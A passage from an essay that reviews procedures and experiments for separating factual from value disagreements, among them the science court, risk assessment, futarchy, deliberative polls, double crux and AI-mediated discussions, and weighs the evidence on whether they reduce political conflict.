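The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted to apply a similar division of labour to national controversies. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) traces the idea to a 1967 article by Kantrowitz about "mixed decisions", in which politicians must act on disputed science and also make a moral or political choice. He distrusted the usual advisory committees because their members often arrived with fixed ideas and were not publicly accountable.

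Kantrowitz proposed a hearing confined to the scientific part of the dispute. Advocates for each side would present their evidence and cross-examine one another before a panel of scientific judges. He suggested choosing judges from neighbouring fields, who would understand the evidence but be less likely to have made up their minds. In 1976 a task force set up under President Gerald Ford and chaired by Kantrowitz worked out what the judges would publish: the uncontested statements, their findings on the contested ones, and a list of questions the evidence could not settle. The judges would not recommend a policy. Elected officials would supply the values and combine them with the findings in the ordinary way, without a formula.

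For a few months the plan looked likely to go ahead. More than 250 people attended a meeting about it in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. Twenty-eight leading scientific organisations endorsed it, and both candidates in that year's presidential election supported the principle.

Critics thought values would enter before the hearing began. Barry Casper argued that choosing which questions to put to the court already involved political judgements. Richard Talbott pointed out that anyone competent to judge a technical dispute had probably formed a firm view of it. Others objected that cross-examination rewards winning over finding the truth. Some feared that officials would treat a verdict as final and ignore its qualifications, leaving dissenting scientists without funding.

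Allan Mazur, a member of the task force, argues in *Separating Disputes Over Facts from Disputes Over Values* (1981) that the separation does not have to be perfect, and that only blatant value statements need to be kept apart from factual ones. He imagines an opponent of apple juice who says that drinking five gallons of it a year is harmful. The court could hear this claim because it contains no open value judgement. But Mazur also notes that it is difficult to show that an effect does not exist. The judges would have to decide how long to search for harm without finding any before dismissing the claim, which is the problem of inductive risk again.

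The science court came closest to a full test in Minnesota, where many farmers were resisting a high-voltage power line across the west of the state. The governor suggested a science court in early 1977, and a mediator spent months trying to get the utilities and the protesters to agree on one. They never did, and the attempt was over by spring 1978. The utilities built the line, and opponents toppled some of its towers. Supporters of the science court said the dispute had gone too far before anyone proposed it. Their explanation is plausible, but it also points to a serious limitation, because a procedure that needs both sides' consent is hardest to start when they are most hostile.

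Washington lost interest too. President Jimmy Carter had endorsed the principle before taking office, but his administration dropped the plan. Kantrowitz concluded that politicians did not want an institution they might not be able to control. He claimed two smaller successes, saying that the threat of a science court had led professional societies to change their advice on routine breast X-rays for women under 50, and that the forerunner of the Department of Energy had used the procedure to compare designs for fusion reactors. Both disputes were mainly among specialists. The Minnesota farmers, by contrast, did not want a power line on their land, and a finding about its effects on health could at most have removed one of their reasons for opposing it.

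### Risk assessment and risk management

American regulators adopted a milder form of separation. Around 1980, critics accused federal agencies of bending their scientific assessments of chemicals to suit decisions they had already made, and some wanted to move the science to a separate body. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, rejected that proposal in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book. It recommended instead that each agency clearly distinguish risk assessment, which estimates how much harm a substance does, from risk management, which decides what to do about it.

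The report defined risk assessment as a process with four steps. Scientists ask whether a substance can cause a disease, how the risk rises with the dose, and how much of it people encounter, and then combine the answers. For example, if one unit a day raises a person's lifetime risk of cancer by 2 in 1,000, and people typically take in a hundredth of that, the added risk is 2 in 100,000. Officials then weigh this figure against the cost of regulation and other social and political considerations.

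Values enter at the second step. Rats in these studies usually receive far larger doses than people do, so someone has to estimate the risk at lower doses. If the risk falls in proportion to the dose, the estimate is 2 in 100,000. If doses below a certain threshold do no harm, it may be zero. The data often fit both assumptions, and the first, more cautious one protects more people at greater cost.

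The Red Book acknowledged this. It listed dozens of points at which an assessor must choose between scientifically defensible inferences, and said that the choice can involve policy as well as science. It recommended that agencies write general guidelines in advance. Such guidelines make the value judgements public and settle them before anyone knows which company a particular choice will help, though they don't remove them. For example, an agency that assumes risk is proportional to dose for every chemical is harder to accuse of bias against one of them.

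In *Understanding Risk* (1996), the council recommended that people with a stake in the decision help choose the questions, and that analysis and discussion inform each other throughout. Under the earlier model, experts could easily have defined the problem before anyone outside the agency was consulted. The psychologist Paul Slovic often uses coal mining to show why the choice of question matters. Between 1950 and 1970, American mines became much safer as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but slightly more dangerous as measured by deaths per miner. Both figures are correct, but a mine owner and a miner's family might disagree about which to use, so an assessor who picks one takes a side.

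The revision still separated facts from values but put some of the value questions first. Hammond and Adelman had used that order, asking what a bullet was for before anyone rated any bullets.

Neither report tested whether its advice reduces conflict, and the record since then is discouraging. Formaldehyde was already in dispute when the Red Book appeared, and it was still in dispute forty years later. The Environmental Protection Agency published a draft assessment of its dangers in 2010 and, after long resistance from industry and some members of Congress, a final one in 2024. A high estimate of risk makes strict rules hard to avoid, so companies that oppose the rules have good reason to contest the estimate. Assessing the science in a separate stage may even encourage scientisation, by showing opponents where to attack.

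### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes a system he calls futarchy, in which anyone willing to bet, rather than experts as a class, would settle the factual questions. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare and make sure officials recorded it accurately. Speculators would bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure. When market prices clearly implied that a policy would raise it, the policy would become law.

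The betting takes place in a pair of decision markets. Suppose the welfare measure is an index from 0 to 100 that officials will measure in five years. In one market, people trade a contract that pays a dollar for each point on the index if the government adopts the policy. In the other, the same contract pays out only if the government rejects the policy. The organisers cancel the trades in the market whose condition isn't met and return the money. If the first contract trades at $62 and the second at $58, traders expect the policy to add four points, and the government adopts it. Someone who thinks the index would reach only 55 under the policy can sell the first contract at $62 and expect to make $7 if the policy passes. People who know something therefore have a financial reason to reveal it through their trades, while those who bet only to support their side can expect to lose money.

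The choice of index depends on values. If the legislature judged a minimum-wage bill by the formula that Clara and Dan use, and traders expected 10,000 lost jobs, the bill would pass with Clara's weight on a lost job and fail with Dan's. Once everyone knew the forecast, a vote on whether the weight should be above or below 10 would be a vote on the bill. Hanson's plan reduces this problem by using one broad measure for all policies, since a legislator who raised the weight on jobs to defeat one bill might also defeat several she liked. The representatives would still have to agree on that measure, including how much weight to give the distant future and things that are hard to quantify.

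Market prices can also give a false impression of a policy's effect. Suppose a policy has no effect. The economy is equally likely to be strong, which puts the index at 110, or weak, which puts it at 90. Officials can see which is coming before traders can, and they adopt the policy in 80 per cent of strong years and 20 per cent of weak ones. Traders should then value the index at 106 if the policy passes and 94 if it does not. The 12-point gap would look like a benefit of the policy, but it would arise only because officials adopt the policy more often in strong years. Letting prices alone decide whether a policy passes would reduce the error, but not if officials could still choose when to put a proposal to the market.

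In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency was preparing a related market in forecasts about the Middle East, which Hanson had helped to design. Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced it as betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. The market was meant only to answer factual questions, but its critics thought the method itself was morally wrong.

The trials that followed have mostly taken place in cryptocurrency organisations. Since late 2023, MetaDAO has let decision markets accept or reject proposals, using the price of its own token instead of a welfare index. In early 2024 a participant tried to buy new tokens cheaply by bidding up the market in favour of his own proposal. Other traders sold to him, and the proposal failed, as Hanson's theory predicts. In 2025 the foundation behind Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, had forecasters choose which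 projects should receive grants by predicting how much money each would attract in deposits to the network. They traded with play money, so they lost little by being wrong, and their forecasts proved far too high. The dollar value of the deposits also rises and falls with cryptocurrency prices, whoever gets the grants.

These trials show that the mechanism can run and can withstand at least a clumsy attempt to rig it. They provide little evidence about polarisation, because the value question was nearly settled from the start. Token holders generally want the price to rise, and those who dislike how the organisation is run can sell, whereas citizens who lose a vote on national welfare cannot leave as easily.

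### Whether the procedures reduce conflict

The Denver dispute is the strongest evidence that these procedures reduce conflict, since people who had fought in public accepted the same bullet. But nobody measured what the two sides thought of each other before and after. The formula may have helped them agree, or they may have liked being asked what mattered to them. They were also lucky that one bullet was better than the old one on every count.

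Seattle had the same dispute in 1974. According to City of Seattle's *Hollow Point Bullets*, its police chief had already changed the ammunition by the time the mayor told the council that November. Council members were concerned that he had not consulted them, and the rowdy hearings revealed an underlying tension between the police and minorities. Choosing a better bullet would not have resolved either problem. If Denver's critics had similar concerns, the three ratings left them out.

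Experiments suggest that people might also go on quarrelling because they apply their own judgement inconsistently. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe studies in which pairs of people who weighed evidence differently had to make a series of joint predictions. Over time, the two came to weigh the evidence in similar ways, but they still disagreed because each applied the new weights inconsistently. This inconsistency caused more of the conflict than the remaining difference in their weights. Outside a laboratory, each might take the other's lapses for bad faith. A formula prevents such lapses because it applies the same weights every time. Hammond's group also wrote a computer program that showed people their own weights and each other's, and this kind of feedback helped resolve conflict faster. These tasks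 had correct answers, though, unlike a dispute about the proper use of force.

Formulas have a good record where someone can check the result. In one study that Dawes reports, 80 graduate students used ten pieces of information to predict the first-year grades of 90 others. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, while adding up the ten pieces with equal weights gave 0.60. This supports using a formula to combine factual predictions, but it cannot show that equal weights are right for choosing police bullets, because no later event will reveal how much an officer's safety should have counted against a suspect's.

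People may still accept a formula because it is fairer than the alternative. When Dawes proposed a points system for dividing fellowship cuts among departments at the University of Oregon, colleagues told him that nobody could systematise human judgement. Six months later, the committee adopted such a system after finding it politically and ethically impossible to make the cuts by intuition.

Hammond and his colleagues also worked on air pollution, water and community planning, but Denver is the case that others retell, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is. Conditions there were unusually good because the city had many bullets to choose from, experts could rate them all on a few scales, and the council had the power to adopt the winner. The method would be harder to apply to a power line, which has few possible routes, all of them crossing somebody's land. With abortion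 it would fail at the first step, since many people on both sides would refuse to weigh their main concern against others.

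## Separating facts and values in public discussion

Most political arguments take place without a formula or a panel of judges. No well-known study has directly tested whether ordinary people argue better when they keep factual and evaluative questions apart. Researchers could do this by randomly assigning pairs of opponents either to work out what a policy would do before discussing what matters, or to discuss the same policy as they liked. They could then compare how far apart the opponents in each pair ended up and what they thought of each other. The nearest evidence comes from people filling in questionnaires alone, and from long events that change many things at once.

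### Explaining a policy and defending it

*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) came closest to a direct test. Earlier research had found that people think they know how a toilet or a combination lock works until someone asks them to explain it. Fernbach and colleagues suspected that the same overconfidence supports strong views on complicated policies.

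In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, including a flat tax, a cap-and-trade scheme for carbon emissions and a later retirement age. Each person then explained in detail how two of the policies would work. Afterwards, their average rating of their understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Among the 87 who stated their position both before and after explaining, the average distance from the neutral midpoint, which could be at most 3, fell from 1.41 to 1.28. That is equivalent to about one answer in eight moving a single step towards the middle.

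In the second experiment, 47 participants explained how the policies would work and 65 listed their reasons for supporting or opposing them. Explaining made people's positions more moderate, but listing reasons did not. In a third experiment, 92 people could give a 20-cent bonus to a group campaigning on the issue. Among those with the strongest views, people who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than people who had listed reasons. Fernbach and colleagues reasoned that people can offer a value, a general principle or hearsay as a reason without knowing much, while trying to explain a policy exposes what they don't know. They suggested that partisans discuss how policies work before they discuss their preferences, which amounts to separating the factual question from the question of values.

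Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, did not reproduce the finding that trying to explain a policy moderates people's positions. They repeated the original study's second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and its third once, with 343, and published their plans in advance. People again reported understanding less after trying to explain a policy, but their positions were no more moderate. None of the key effects was statistically significant, and only one was large enough for the much smaller original study to have had a reasonable chance of detecting it. Crawford and Ruscio did find that justifying a belief strengthens it, as earlier research had reported.

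Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, found the opposite of the original American result. Their 5,139 participants in Hong Kong took more extreme positions when they had to explain their understanding of a policy. The issues were more controversial than the American ones, and the city had recently been through a violent political conflict. People who have argued about a policy for months may treat a request to explain it as one more chance to make their case.

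Explaining seems to do little to increase goodwill either. *I know that I know nothing* reports experiments with 296 and 492 people on whether doubting one's own understanding of policies reduces dislike of people who disagree. Participants became less sure that they understood the policies, but the larger experiment found no reduction in prejudice.

The finding that holds up is that people admit to knowing less about a policy after they try to explain it. Whether they then change their position should depend on their reasons for holding it. Julia opposes the minimum-wage rise whether it would eliminate 5,000 jobs or 15,000, so she could admit to having no idea which figure is right and still oppose it.

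### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

Discussing an issue with others might achieve more than explaining it alone. A deliberative poll, a format developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, brings a random sample of voters together for a weekend. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual order. Participants answer a questionnaire and receive briefing materials that advisers with opposing views have checked for balance. In small moderated groups, they discuss the arguments for and against each proposal and agree on questions for experts, who answer them in a session for everybody. The groups then meet again to weigh the trade-offs, according to Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy*. At the end, everyone answers the questionnaire again in private, and the group does not try to reach a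 verdict.

Citizens' assemblies usually last longer and end with a recommendation. In 2004, about 160 people in British Columbia spent months learning about electoral systems, then held public hearings before debating which system to propose. Ireland's assembly on abortion, which met in 2016 and 2017, heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists, campaign groups and women with personal experience before its members voted.

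Both formats send most factual questions to experts and leave citizens to weigh what matters, but neither has a rule that separates the two. Arguments for a proposal in a briefing paper typically combine a prediction with a claim about what matters, and participants can raise either at any time.

The best-documented deliberative poll, "America in One Room", brought together 526 registered voters in Dallas in September 2019 to discuss 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A comparison group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending. Before the event, Republicans and Democrats were sharply opposed on 26 of the proposals. By the end, they had moved closer on 22 of these. Gaps chosen for being large tend to shrink a little when measured again, but on 20 of the 26 proposals the gap narrowed significantly more than in the comparison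 group.

Democrats and Republicans also came to like each other more. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The comparison group's ratings hardly changed.

The parties sometimes converged because one moved much further than the other. Support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from 82 to 59 per cent among Democrats, while opposition rose from 63 to 71 per cent among Republicans, so their average positions ended up closer together. Participants had worried that a single national figure ignored differences between places. In the weighted model, Democrats from expensive cities could have raised their estimates of job losses after learning how many jobs the rise might eliminate elsewhere. They could also have met people whose jobs were at risk and given those jobs more weight. The questionnaire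 recorded only the change in support, so it cannot show whether their factual estimates or their values changed.

Even if the organisers had strictly separated the two questions, the event could not have shown that doing so helped, because participants also received balanced information, had trained moderators, and spent three days with the same dozen or so people. Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, attributed much of the effect to this personal contact. He told Stanford News (2021) that people "began to see one another as human beings", and attitudes shifted as participants learned how a policy would affect others in the room. Fishkin and colleagues note that in some earlier deliberative polls, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. The information alone is therefore probably not what changed people's attitudes, but the effects of contact,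 moderation and discussion can't be distinguished. To isolate the effect of separating the questions, organisers would have to run two sets of groups at the same event and vary only the agenda.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, found that by July 2020, ten months later, participants' policy views had moved most of the way back, and the remaining difference from the comparison group had almost disappeared. Their voting plans still differed just before the 2020 election, when participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the comparison group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to greater political engagement.

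Comparing many forums can help show which features matter. In *How Deliberation Happens*, Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) examined 19 deliberative forums. They asked participants to sort 20 to 40 statements about an issue from "most agree" to "most disagree" and to rank the policy options. For each pair of participants, they calculated how similar their views on the statements were and how similar their policy rankings were. A group scores well if pairs agree about the policies to a similar extent as they agree about the issue. Scores rose in most forums, and rose most where organisers had first spent time helping participants form a group with shared norms for discussion.

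This measure, too, cannot register whether a group separates facts from values, because it counts both as "considerations". In one forum about a road through an Australian rainforest, the statements included the factual claim that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs and the evaluative claim that nobody should develop World Heritage areas. Mixing the two can also give good reasoning a low score. Anna and Ben would agree on nearly every statement about the minimum wage except the number of lost jobs, yet they would rank the options in opposite orders. They would lower their group's score even though each position follows from its premises. Scoring the factual and evaluative statements separately would show this.

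Experiments with AI mediators change fewer things at once. Lisa Argyle and colleagues (2023) paired about 1,600 Americans with opposing views on gun regulation to talk online. In some pairs, a language model suggested more courteous ways for one person to phrase their messages. This improved the conversation and made people more willing to respect their opponents' right to their views, but it did not change their positions on guns. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) had a model draft statements of common ground for small groups in Britain, then revise them in response to criticism. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Neither experiment required people to separate facts from values, so goodwill and agreement can evidently grow without that step. But a mediator that can follow the same script with hundreds of groups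 would make it easier to test whether the step adds anything.

### Agreeing about what deserves consideration

People who will never agree on a policy might still agree on what they are disagreeing about. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, call this meta-consensus, which can concern values, beliefs or options. Opponents have meta-consensus on values when each accepts that the other's values are legitimate, though they rank them differently. They have it on beliefs when each accepts that a reasonable person could hold the other's beliefs, and on options when they agree on which choices are open and how those choices relate to one another.

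The Australian road, the Bloomfield Track, is their main example. Three groups had formed around it:

| Group | What matters most | Expected effect of the road | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The local community | Helps the community | Keep it |
| Preservationists | The environment | Harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, though the community matters too | Helps the environment, for instance by drawing attention to it through tourism | Keep it |

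Like Anna and Ben, Preservationists and Optimists share their main value but disagree about a fact. Pragmatists and Optimists want the same policy for different reasons. Someone who knew only which groups wanted the road closed would miss both relationships.

A jury of twelve citizens met to discuss five options for a road. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors, but by the end seven wanted to close the road. None of them had ever been hostile to the community or the environment, but many had assumed that any gain for one meant a loss for the other. The discussion weakened that assumption. Dryzek and Niemeyer think people often already agree about which values are legitimate, and that campaigners hide this agreement by portraying their opponents as enemies of something everybody cares about.

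Agreement about how options differ can make voting easier. If everyone accepts that the options differ mainly in how much access they give to the forest, a person who most wants a paved road should prefer a gravel one to a rough track. When everyone's rankings follow a single scale like this, one option normally beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, so the outcome does not depend on the order of voting.

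Their hardest case began as a dispute over whether an issue was moral or factual. In Colorado, 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians, met regularly to advise the state on HIV and AIDS. One activist refused to continue unless the group treated AIDS as a public health issue instead of a moral one. A Christian participant replied that people would keep putting themselves in danger if nobody treated it as moral. Neither side accepted the other's description. They agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit communities with a range of moral views, and each side accepted measures it disliked. The activists accepted moral education in schools, and the Christians accepted sexually explicit material aimed at gay men. Many of the Christians still opposed legal protection for gay people, so the agreement did not depend on the two sides respecting each other.

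Under this kind of agreement, Anna and Ben would each accept that an honest person could believe the other's estimate. They would still vote differently, but neither would have to blame the other's vote on callousness. Such agreement works less well when one of the beliefs is plainly false. Dryzek and Niemeyer want to exclude "crackpot science", but somebody has to decide what counts, and climate sceptics will dispute the decision. Dryzek and Niemeyer's evidence also comes from a few small groups whose members had agreed to talk.

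### Looking for the crux

Another method, "double crux", is meant to find the exact claim a disagreement depends on. It is taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, a Californian nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. A belief is a crux for someone if rejecting it would change their position. Two people state their disagreement as precisely as they can, and each lists the beliefs their own position depends on. They then look for a claim that one accepts and the other rejects, and whose truth would decide the matter for both. They spend the rest of the conversation on that claim.

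Anna and Ben's double crux is the claim that the rise will eliminate fewer than 12,500 jobs. Anna believes it and Ben doesn't, and each would change sides if proved wrong. Clara and Dan both expect 10,000 lost jobs, so their double crux is the value question of whether one lost job outweighs ten pay rises. Anna and Emil have no factual double crux, because she would change sides above 12,500 lost jobs and he would change sides below about 6,700. If the true figure lay between the two, they would still disagree because they weigh lost jobs against pay rises differently. Looking for cruxes would therefore help pairs like Anna and Ben or Clara and Dan argue about the right question, and Anna and Emil would learn that a study might not settle their disagreement.

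A position may not depend on one claim. A critic writing as Thrasymachus on the forum LessWrong objected in 2017 that people usually hold a view for many reasons, each of moderate weight. Suppose Max counts the higher pay as 40 in favour of the rise, and its effects on jobs, prices and small firms as 30 each against, for a total of −50. Evidence that removed any one objection would still leave him at −20, so he has no crux, but evidence that removed any two would make him a supporter.

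Double crux also relies on people knowing what would change their minds, and Lilley and Wheaton found that they often don't. Someone could sincerely name a crux, lose the argument about it and then discover another. The evidence for the method comes mostly from people who teach and practise it, and people who attend reasoning workshops are probably more willing than most to change their minds. The method's logic is sound for people like Anna and Ben, but no controlled comparison with ordinary discussion has shown how often it works.

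### Bringing values into the open

Some researchers advise against trying to keep values out of factual discussion. The American political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that appeals to the common good often favour the powerful. When disadvantaged people have to put aside their particular concerns, they also lose the chance to tell their own stories, which is one of their best ways of being heard.

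Kahan objects that people hear a cultural message even in a purely practical argument. He therefore proposed policies that affirm opposing outlooks at once, an approach he calls expressive overdetermination in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Cognitive illiberalism & expressive overdetermination*. He expects people to judge the facts more fairly once a policy no longer threatens anybody's standing.

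Kahan's examples include tradable pollution permits, which environmentalists can see as a limit on industry and people who admire business can see as proof that markets solve problems. Another is France's 1975 abortion law, which allowed a woman in distress to have an abortion early in pregnancy but left her to judge whether she was in distress. Opponents of abortion could take the law as a statement that abortion needs a grave reason, and supporters could take it as trusting women to decide.

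Some experiments support the idea. Republicans in Campbell and Kay's study more readily accepted a forecast of global warming when the proposed remedy relied on free markets. Kahan and colleagues (2015) found that people in the United States and England disagreed less along cultural lines about a climate study if they had first read about geoengineering, which appeals to admirers of technology, than if they had read about limits on emissions. In both experiments, the proposed remedy changed how people judged evidence, as Kahan would predict. But neither tested a real policy, and campaigners would have good reason to tell people which side had really won. A policy designed to please everyone may also do less good than one some people oppose.

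Kubin and colleagues (2021) found that people respect opponents who share personal experiences more than opponents who cite facts. Their 15 studies included conversations with strangers about guns and the comments under YouTube videos about abortion. Experiences won the most respect when they were relevant to the issue and involved harm. In moral disagreements, people doubted an opponent's facts more than their experiences, but they believed both when the disagreement had no moral content. This is a problem for advice to settle the facts first, because people may distrust facts precisely when values divide them.

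Experience is no substitute for evidence, though. A man who describes losing his job after a wage rise shows listeners what it is like to be out of work, and they may reasonably change how much weight they give to unemployment. But his story is almost no evidence of how many others lost their jobs, and a listener who raises their estimate because of it is treating one case as a count. The studies measured respect, and opponents who respect each other may still hold different beliefs.

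Puryear and Gray (2024), in *Using “Balanced Pragmatism” in Political Discussions Increases Cross-Partisan Respect*, tested an approach that combines values and facts. A speaker acknowledges the concerns of both sides, then looks for a solution that would work in practice. In one experiment, 100 Democrats who favoured gun control read comments about mass shootings. One gun-rights supporter argued in detail that gun laws would have little effect on such shootings. Another, just as committed to gun rights, said lawmakers should weigh different perspectives and was open to laws that would realistically reduce gun violence. The second earned much more respect. When participants chose whom they would most like to talk to about guns, 56 per cent picked this opponent and only 32 per cent picked a commenter who shared their view.

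The second commenter may have won respect partly by conceding something, since being open to some gun laws brings a person closer to supporters of gun control, and people tend to like those whose views are nearer their own. Puryear and Gray also had 296 people read other participants' comments on immigration. Readers were about twice as likely to choose to talk to a balanced opponent as to one who argued logically (25 per cent against 13). But the researchers had picked the comments that best fitted each description, and balanced ones were rare. When they instructed people to write balanced comments, the average score for balance and pragmatism was only 2.2 out of 6. Writers found this harder than making a logical case and did not expect it to earn them more respect.

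The logical arguments in these experiments were one-sided rather than neutral, so the experiments do not show that keeping facts and values apart is a mistake. Puryear and Gray also did not measure whether readers changed their positions on guns or immigration. A calmer conversation gives Anna and Ben a better chance of finding out that they disagree only about a number, but one of them still has to ask what the other expects to happen.
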